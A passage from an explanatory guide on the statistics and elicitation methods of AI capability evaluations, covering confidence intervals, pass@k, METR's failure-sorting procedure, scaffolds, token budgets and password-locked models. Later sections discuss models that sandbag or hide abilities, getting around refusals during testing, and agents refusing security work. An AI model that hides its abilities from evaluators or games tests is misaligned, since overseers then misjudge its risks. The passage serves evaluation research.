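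### Tasks that share a source

So far the formulas have assumed that each task is an independent draw. If the charity took its 60 reports from six libraries, ten from each, an agent that misunderstood one library's code might fail all ten of its reports. Survey statisticians have a formula, the design effect, for how much this multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation that lies between sources. With ten reports per library and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. This raises the standard error from 5.9 to 8.2 points, about what 32 independent reports would give.

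Once the results are in, an evaluator can use Miller's clustered standard error instead:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + S/n²)

To get S, the evaluator takes every pair of different tasks from the same source, multiplies the two tasks' deviations from the average score, adds up the products and doubles the total. S is positive if the model tends to succeed or fail together on tasks from the same source. For Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

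Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether evaluators can predict the loss of precision beforehand. In one experiment, a small mathematics model answered school problems written as templates, each with many variants. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 per cent intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only about half the time. The coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified were much less alike within a source, and 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random from the whole set.

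The clustered method fails when there are very few sources, because it is hard to estimate how much repositories differ from only two of them. Intervals that Qiu made by resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53 per cent of the time with two repositories, and never with one. Estimating ρ from other data worked much better. Results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3 per cent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories and the prediction allowed for the small number of repositories. Without that allowance, the errors were 25 to 35 per cent.

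### Comparing two models

Suppose a second agent repairs 36 of the same 60 reports, or 60 per cent. Using only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 8.7 points, and the interval for the 10-point difference runs from −7 to +27. The team can get a narrower interval by pairing the results, which means comparing the agents on each report. Suppose both agents repaired 35 reports, only the first repaired 7, only the second repaired 1, and neither repaired 17. The team scores each report +1 if only the first agent repaired it, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these 60 scores divided by √60, or 4.6 points, which gives an interval from 1 to 19. Pairing helps whenever the two models tend to fail on the same tasks, and it needs no extra runs, so there is seldom a reason to skip it.

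Before running anything, a team can calculate how many tasks it needs to detect a difference of a given size, δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B)/δ²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two models' true success rates. In Miller's example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and do not vary between runs. Detecting a difference of 3 points should then take about 727 questions. Miller reports about 969 because he uses 1/9 for ω², but his own formula gives 1/12. With one pass-or-fail run per question, the number needed rises to about 3,600.

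On the same assumptions, with 60 reports and one run each, the charity could reliably detect only a difference of 23 points or more. Ten runs per report would lower that to 12 points. Many published comparisons of agents use samples about this small, so differences of a few points between agents mean very little.

### Small samples

In the paired comparison above, the two agents' results differed on only eight reports, which split 7 to 1. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7 per cent of the time, as with eight coin tosses. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, even though the interval from 1 to 19 excluded zero. The two conclusions differ because the interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Eight informative results are too few for that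 approximation to be reliable.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that evaluators should stop using this approximation for small tests. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the normal 95 per cent interval did so 92.5 per cent of the time, and it did worse with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators make by repeatedly resampling their own data, also failed in small samples. Two simple alternatives worked well. One is the Wilson interval:

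(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The other method is Bayesian, which starts with every success rate equally likely and updates on the results. This gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. The simulation favoured this method somewhat, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. But the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones when the team tried other distributions.

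Miller recommends the normal formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works there, so their disagreement is narrow. The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is also modest. For the charity's 42 out of 60, the Wilson interval is 57 to 80 per cent, which is close to the normal one. The normal formula fails seriously near 0 and 100 per cent. For example, it gives a model that fails all 20 of its tasks an interval from 0 to 0. Evaluations of dangerous abilities often produce such results. Since the Wilson interval takes one line of code, evaluators may as well use it everywhere. The charity could require the whole interval to lie above its bar, in which case the agent would have to repair 55 of the 60 reports.

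### Ten runs of a cyber range

AISI's 2026 results on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for a model to attack, show how little ten runs can settle. A model completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) completed it in 6 of 10. The 95 per cent intervals are:

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2 to 58% | 11 to 60% | 7 to 65% |
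| 6 of 10 | 30 to 90% | 31 to 83% | 26 to 88% |

The intervals overlap heavily, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear, so an interval for the difference itself is a better check. A standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives −12 to +60 points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, so a gap at least this large in either direction would be unremarkable if the two versions were equally able. The Bayesian calculation gives a more favourable result, a 90 per cent probability that the newer checkpoint is better, but it is based on the assumption that every pair of success rates was equally likely to begin with. The runs make an improvement plausible but don't demonstrate it. They do establish the existence claim for both versions, on this range and with the token budget that AISI allowed.

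Detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent with 80 per cent reliability takes about 40 runs of each version. A team should fix the number of runs in advance or use a stopping rule designed for repeated looks. If it instead adds runs until the difference looks convincing, each extra look increases the chance of a false result. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the intervals reach a width chosen beforehand. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops a Bayesian stopping rule and checks it by comparing full sets of 2,000 trials with the same sets cut off where the rule would have stopped.

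### Zero successes and repeated attempts

When every run fails, the natural question is how high the true success rate could still be. If the rate is p, a model fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model succeeds in 0 of 20 runs, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is about 14 per cent. The bound is 26 per cent for 0 of 10, 6 per cent for 0 of 50 and 1 per cent for 0 of 300, so 3/n is a good approximation when n is large. The exact two-sided interval for 0 of 20 extends to 17 per cent because it allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. A plan should specify whether the team will report the one-sided bound or the two-sided interval. Twenty runs of one task give a bound only for that task.

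Even a low success rate matters if somebody can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A result of 0 successes in 20 runs cannot exclude a success rate of 14 per cent, which would raise that chance to 78 per cent. An evaluator could therefore see 20 failures from a model that would probably succeed for an attacker who made ten attempts. Whether this is a realistic worry depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success and whether a failed attempt reveals the attack.

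Evaluators call this measure pass@k. Inserting the measured success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The unbiased estimator, which Qiu takes from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, uses n runs with c successes, where n is at least k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With one success in ten runs and k = 5, it gives 50 per cent, whereas using the measured rate of 10 per cent in the simpler formula gives 41 per cent.

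The team should calculate pass@k separately for each task and then average the results. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 10 per cent and its average pass@10 is 45 per cent, but calculating pass@10 from the average success rate would give 65 per cent. Extra attempts add nothing on tasks that a model always passes or always fails, so they help most on tasks that it solves occasionally.

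### The case for hierarchical Bayesian models

Evaluation runs are grouped within tasks, and tasks within subject areas. A hierarchical model gives each task or subject its own success rate and assumes that these rates come from a shared distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from the data. Each group's results therefore help to estimate the other groups' rates, which is called partial pooling. Suppose the charity's agent repairs 3 of 4 time-zone bugs, while its results on other kinds of bug suggest a rate near 30 per cent and carry as much weight as ten extra runs. Ten runs at that rate would add 3 successes, so the estimate for time-zone bugs falls from 75 per cent to (3 + 3)/(4 + 10), or about 43 per cent.

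Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical Bayesian models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas Miller's methods need roughly 20 to 30 in each group. Needing less data matters because a single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. The argument is sound in principle, but their three demonstrations don't really test it. Even GAIA, which they describe as short of data, has 11,650 results. The GAIA demonstration does support the more limited claim that a statistical model fits agent results better when it lets each task have its own success rate.

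Some of the other advantages that Luettgau and colleagues describe are less convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47 per cent on 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the answers is about 78 per cent, because there are far more reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two scores. Averaging the two percentages would have given the same midpoint without a Bayesian model. They also conclude that two models perform equally well when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Under that rule, having little data on one model makes a finding of equality more likely, because that model's interval is wider. A model with 5 successes in 10 runs has an interval of about 23 to 77 per cent, which contains the interval of a model with 400 successes in 1,000, but this doesn't show that the two are equal.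 To show equality, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check that the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

Bayesian methods require a prior, the set of assumptions made before seeing the data. Critics object that the prior is subjective, and Luettgau and colleagues reply that writing it down exposes the assumptions to criticism. That is a good answer as long as the prior is written into the plan before the test, because the prior can determine the result when there are very few data points.

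Hierarchical models don't have to be Bayesian. Keller and colleagues applied generalized linear mixed models, a long-established family of hierarchical models, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their accuracy estimates were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals, though the method depends on more assumptions about the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistical tool for small evaluations, uses non-Bayesian methods but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations is evidence for the Bayesian side. It sees a far greater risk in reporting no uncertainty at all.

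For a single success rate, the choice between Bayesian and frequentist methods hardly matters. After 0 successes in 20 runs, the Bayesian upper bound is 13.3 per cent and the frequentist one is 13.9 per cent. Hierarchical models are worth their extra complexity when a team has many groups with only a few results in each. No standard yet settles which method evaluators should use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

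### When a model outgrows the tasks

Better statistics can't make up for missing tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50 per cent of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR uses the model's successes and failures to fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the interval around this estimate ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's suite has too few very long tasks to show where such a model begins to fail regularly, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

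A simplified example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a model completes 16 of 20 four-hour tasks and 14 of 20 eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50 per cent at 24 hours. If the model had completed 13 of the eight-hour tasks, the curve would cross at 14 hours, and if it had completed 15, at 113 hours. METR fits its curve to many more tasks, so a single result changes its estimates less, but they are still uncertain in this way whenever the crossing point is near or beyond the longest tasks. The upper end of the interval then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, while the lower end is based on tasks the model attempted. More runs of short tasks would barely help, because the model already passes most of them. METR needs more long tasks, which are the most expensive to build and to time people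 on.

### Picking the best of many setups

Evaluators usually try several prompts and scaffolds and report the best score. Suppose a team tries 20 setups on 50 tasks each, and every setup has a true success rate of 30 per cent. Each score then has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or about 42 per cent. With a threshold of 40 per cent, at least one setup would reach it about 83 per cent of the time, even though every setup's true rate is below it.

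Trying many setups and choosing the one with the highest score is sensible, because in practice some setups really are better. But it is a mistake to report that score, because it includes the luck that helped the setup get chosen. If the team runs the chosen setup on 50 fresh test tasks, that luck doesn't carry over, and the expected score in this example is 30 per cent again.

The inflation is smaller when the setups' errors are correlated, as they usually are when all 20 setups run on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score together, so it doesn't help any one setup win. If every pair of setups has the same correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the winner would score about 36 per cent. That score still includes the luck shared by all the setups, and the team can't tell whether its tasks were easy or hard.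 Fresh tasks remove the selection bias whether or not the errors are correlated, but they can be used this way only once. If the team sees the result, adjusts the prompt and runs the same tasks again, they have become development tasks.

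## Drawing out what the model can do

Each elicitation method changes something different about the test, so a model that gains nothing from one can gain a lot from another. If a team tries 20 setups, the highest-scoring one may bring out more of the model's ability than the others, or it may have scored highest by chance.

### What each method changes

Prompting changes only the text that the model reads. The charity's team could tell its agent to reproduce each fault before editing any code, or show it a few old reports with good repairs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on prompting and other kinds of elicitation. Two of the best-known prompting techniques are few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to work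 through a problem step by step. Reasoning models now work step by step without being asked, so chain-of-thought prompting probably adds less than it did in 2023.

Tools change what the model can do besides writing text. A calculator replaces mental arithmetic, and a command line lets the charity's agent run the library's tests and see which ones fail. A bad tool can also hold a model back, such as a browser that omits the part of a web page the task depends on.

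The scaffold controls what the model sees at each step and what happens to its output. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two scaffolds that METR uses. In the simpler one, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long task the scaffold also has to drop or summarise some of what has happened.

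Repeated attempts help only if the team has a way to pick out a good one. If the charity's agent writes ten repairs for a report and each has a 10 per cent chance of being right, at least one is probably right, but picking one at random still succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The team could submit the most common answer (majority voting), run the library's existing tests on each repair, or train a second model (a verifier) to rate them. Majority voting fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. A verifier adds to the cost. In one case that Davidson and colleagues describe, generating and rating 100 candidate solutions made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

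A larger inference budget lets the model reason for longer, take more steps and recover from more mistakes. Evaluators can increase the budget without any special skill, as long as they can pay for it.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Evaluators can train the model on demonstrations of good work, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training. But outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a model, or can do so only through a limited service from the developer.

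Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, which can hide an ability from an evaluator who has only the public version. The cleanest solution is for the developer to supply a version without that training and with any separate filters switched off. Otherwise evaluators must try to get around the refusals, and a low score may reflect their lack of success in doing so rather than the model's lack of ability. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on or off and why, along with any methods they used to bypass them and the effects.

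### METR's procedure on an invented set of failures

In 2024, METR published an example procedure for deciding which failures to fix and which to count. METR wrote it with dangerous autonomous abilities in mind, but the steps also work for the charity's agent. Suppose the team writes 40 extra bug reports as development tasks and keeps the 60 original reports as test tasks.

The first step is basic elicitation. The team fine-tunes the model, if necessary, to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. The team also provides the best available scaffold, which should at least let the model reason step by step, use a command line and handle tasks longer than its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the team uses the one that performs best. The model shouldn't be noticeably worse than older models at basics such as formatting a command correctly, since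 that would suggest a problem with the setup.

The agent then repairs 18 of the 40 development reports. The team reads the other 22 transcripts and sorts the failures into METR's three types:

| What went wrong | Runs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold cut off the end of long bug reports | 4 | Spurious |
| The agent wrote a plan and left the repair to a human | 3 | Spurious |
| The agent refused to reproduce a security fault | 2 | Spurious |
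| The agent checked every step so carefully that it ran out of tokens | 4 | Tradeoff |
| The agent's summary of its earlier work left out a detail it needed | 3 | Tradeoff |
| The agent reasoned wrongly about daylight saving and repeating events | 4 | Real |
| The agent overlooked information from earlier in the task | 2 | Real |

A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would also work on almost any other set of tasks. All bugs in the scaffold, the task or the computers are spurious. METR gives three tests for a model's bad habits: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the habit, a model such as GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and its errors should consistently go in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how many tokens it needs therefore has a spurious failure. If the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes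 underestimates, METR calls the failure real, because there is no obvious fix and nobody knows whether the model could easily learn the skill.

In a tradeoff, an easy fix for these tasks may do harm on others. For example, telling the agent to check less would save the four runs that ran out of tokens, but it would probably let through some careless repairs on other tasks.

The team works on the most important causes. It repairs the scaffold, tells the agent that no human will finish the job, and uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse security work. It also shows the agent how many tokens it has left, improves the instructions for summaries, and adds general advice on daylight saving, which helps in only one of the four runs. Under METR's stopping rule, the team must first fix or correct for every spurious failure. It must then either deal with all the major types of failure, or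 deal with the top five causes and find that new types are appearing. When the charity's agent tries the development tasks again, it repairs 31, and four of the nine failures are of kinds the team hasn't seen before. The team has worked on the five biggest causes, so it can stop, even though some real failures remain.

The agent succeeds on 42 of the 60 test tasks. Of the 18 failures, two are crashes, one is a refusal that persisted after the change of model, three are runs that used up their tokens on checking, and 12 are real failures. METR lets the team handle a spurious failure in three ways: fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Both crashed tasks succeed when rerun, and the team counts the refusal as a success, which raises the score to 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent.

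The three tradeoffs depend on a choice the team made earlier. METR allows a team either to try to fix a tradeoff on the development tasks and accept any failures that remain, or to correct for it on the test tasks as well. The charity's team took the first option. Under the second, the score could have been 48 out of 60, exactly the charity's bar of 80 per cent. The team has to choose while it is still working on the development tasks, before it knows which option would allow the agent to meet the bar.

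Counting a refusal as a success is appropriate when the claim is about the model's underlying ability. But the charity needs to know what the agent will do for it next month, so it should correct only the failures it can also prevent in real use.

Next, the team looks for warning signs. A task may be faulty if its score is far above those on equally difficult tasks, or if repeated runs give wildly different results, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Success should fall as tasks get harder. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on extremely hard ones may be lucky guesses. A development score well above the test score suggests that the team has fitted the setup too closely to the development tasks. Here the development score is 77.5 per cent and the test score is 75 per cent, so there is no sign of this.

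METR also treats it as a sign of gaming if excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the score. It is much stricter about removing successes than about excusing failures. A team that thinks a model has memorised a solution needs specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations. The team should change and rerun a task for being too easy only if it finds a clear bug or a human finds the task easier than before. These rules suit cases where a developer wants its model to look harmless. Someone selling a maintenance agent wants it to look capable, so the charity should check the successes as suspiciously as the failures.

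Finally, the team describes why the agent failed in each unsuccessful test run. It then signs an attestation that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin it has added for future improvements is large enough. The team doesn't have to rule out that another team trying a hundred strategies would find one that works. METR would ideally test the attestation by having a second team try to beat the score. A third party can also read the failed transcripts to check that the team sorted them honestly.

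When METR published the procedure, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or shown by experiment that the three types are natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Resources* page, which collected this material, labelled it version 0.1. METR estimated that an experienced small team could do the work within a month, and warned that misclassifying failures could make the result too low or too high.

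### What evaluators do now

METR's more recent work keeps some of these steps in a lighter form. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR said it had done only basic elicitation and so couldn't say with confidence whether the results showed the model's full capabilities. By February 2026, it was making most of its time-horizon measurements with ReAct and Triframe, which it had not optimised specifically for any single developer's models.

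METR found no statistically significant difference between developers' own coding scaffolds and its general scaffolds, although many people had suspected that the developers' would do much better. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Where a developer's scaffold did far worse on a task, METR read the transcripts for technical faults. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of a stray space or line break, so METR rescored those runs. A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and a person reviewed the ones it flagged.

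The transcripts still contained failures that the team would have had to fix under the 2024 procedure. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help, although there was no user. METR thought minor changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might moderately improve the developers' scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show the best that either could do.

AISI standardised its own approach in July 2025. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises its checklist, which has three aims: scientific rigour, sharing what researchers learn, and craftsmanship. For rigour, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot, and keep information about the test tasks out of the tuning. To share what they learn, they report results in a common format, including what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. For craftsmanship, they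 fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques until they run out of promising ones. AISI says the more intuitive parts of the checklist are still evolving.

The Network's guide cites AISI's protocol for dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators explore freely with two to five tasks, tune on 70 to 80 per cent, and keep 20 to 30 per cent for the final measurement. They also record every setting they tried and discarded. The guide calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But if there are few tasks to begin with, the suggested split leaves very few for the final measurement. If the charity divided its 60 reports this way, it might explore with three, tune on 42 and test on 15. A score of 70 per cent on 15 tasks has a standard error of about 12 points, twice as large as with all 60.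 The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in each set matters more, so it is better to write separate development tasks when a team has the resources.

### How large the gains are

AISI justifies all this effort by saying that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The figure goes back to the review by Davidson and colleagues. They defined the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

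1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed a study in which a model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier on school mathematics problems. They estimated that the larger model had taken 26 times as much computation to train, so adding the verifier improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did.

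Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the study, published under the same title, says that some enhancements offer gains equivalent to "5 to 20x more compute", and AISI uses the same range. Many of the original figures are lower bounds, though, so 20 is not an upper limit. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took the estimates from other people's papers, which differed in more than the enhancement. They had little confidence in any single estimate.

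Some of the estimates depend on a very rough extrapolation. If multiplying training computation by r adds G points to a score, and an enhancement adds g points, they estimate the gain as

r^(g/G)

For one agent scaffold, Davidson and colleagues had a 39-point improvement and only two models from which to estimate the effect of computation. The models differed tenfold in computation and by 15 points in score, so the improvement was equivalent to multiplying computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the scores had differed by 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90. For one mathematics benchmark, the method gave a factor of more than a million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. The review is good evidence that elicitation could matter a great deal for models of 2020 to 2023, but an evaluator can't use it to decide how large a margin to add to the score of a 2026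 model, whose developer has already built in many of these techniques.

METR (2024) measured separately how much the developer's further training and the evaluator's own work improved an agent's score. It gave agents 195 fairly easy tasks that it hadn't used to develop them, with 500,000 tokens for each task. The tasks fell into 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 scored 5 per cent, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, scored 30 per cent. This gain was comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a trained model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

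METR took this as tentative evidence that evaluators can't easily add much once a developer has fine-tuned a model competently to act as an agent. It cautioned that the gains it measured may be too large, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and had included some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed on them. On the other hand, it had no access to the model's weights and left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless choice of scaffold could easily have lowered performance by more than METR's improvements raised it.

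### Larger inference budgets

The 500,000 tokens that METR allowed in 2024 were enough for its agents' scores to level off. In later studies, scores kept rising with much larger budgets. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, as agents attacking two simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau. Anyone who could pay for the tokens could get this gain without special technical skill.

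*UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an article in The Decoder, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. On two software benchmarks, success rose by about 25 per cent when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the budgets where scores level off with those typical of published tests. It warns that newer models may be getting better at using extra tokens, and that low-budget tests may miss this progress.

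AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model scores 30 per cent with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling. It would reach about 47 per cent with 10 million and 63 per cent with 100 million. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI also found that the smallest number of tokens any agent used to succeed grew with the time a human would need, though with a lot of variation. If every task has the same budget, the model is therefore most likely to run out of tokens on the long ones, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it can't do them.

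More tokens don't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an offensive security benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS v1. On Cybench, extra spending often gave agents more chances to explore and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, it often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the clue it needed, and the runs that spent the most weren't necessarily the most successful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that scores eventually level off for models of every release period it examined. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much computation at inference to make up the difference. Whether scores plateau seems to depend on the task, so evaluators should plot their own results against the budget.

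Evaluators can estimate an agent's success rate at smaller token budgets without extra runs. From the finished transcripts, they count every run that hadn't succeeded by, say, 1 million tokens as a failure at that budget. This works best if the agent didn't know its budget. An agent that knows it has 10 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, even though it would have worked faster if it had only 1 million.

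### One model on two scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent on the Standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize tested six settings for how much the model reasons:

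| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The main difference between the scaffolds is memory. On the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The run with the better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

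Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why memory mattered for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

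A team following METR's 2024 procedure might well have found this problem by reading transcripts, because the procedure's list of tradeoffs includes scaffolds that lose important information when they shorten the history. A team that only raised the reasoning effort would have seen the Standard score climb steadily from the low setting to the maximum, and could have taken 62.7 per cent for roughly the limit of the model's ability.

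ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the other scaffold to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the second scaffold with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made this comparison itself. The fair comparison is between the two models' Standard scores, where Astra's 62.7 per cent is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8.

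### Testing the methods on hidden abilities

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability the evaluators have missed. Researchers can get round this by training a model to hide an ability, then checking how much of it each elicitation method recovers. They usually do this with a password-locked model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how to build one by fine-tuning a model to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and wrongly when it doesn't. The model's score with the password is the level the methods should be able to reach without it.

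*The Elicitation Game* used these models and added circuit-broken models, whose hidden ability is harder to recover. Their training changes the internal representations as well as the answers when the password is missing. The study compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, and the study recommends fine-tuning whenever possible.

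The result for programming matters more for agent evaluations, which also require long, open-ended answers. A team that had tested its prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted them too much. An earlier paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), also found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

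Fine-tuning may teach a model something new instead of revealing what it already knew. A handful of demonstrations on one subject is unlikely to teach a model a whole range of others, so the 2024 result is good evidence that fine-tuning recovered existing abilities. New learning is a much more likely explanation when the model has seen thousands of demonstrations on the tested subject. The distinction may not matter for a safety decision, because an ability that someone can add cheaply is also a risk, but it matters a lot for a claim about the model before fine-tuning.

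The bigger limitation is that password-locked models fail artificially, because they were trained to hide a complete ability that one change can bring back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that they may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training or reasoning in the moment. Fine-tuning also can't fix a poor scaffold that discards the notes of a model that isn't hiding an ability. Success on a locked model should therefore be a minimum requirement for an elicitation method. METR suggested running a whole evaluation on a locked model to check that locking didn't change the final score, but did not require this.

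### How much effort is enough

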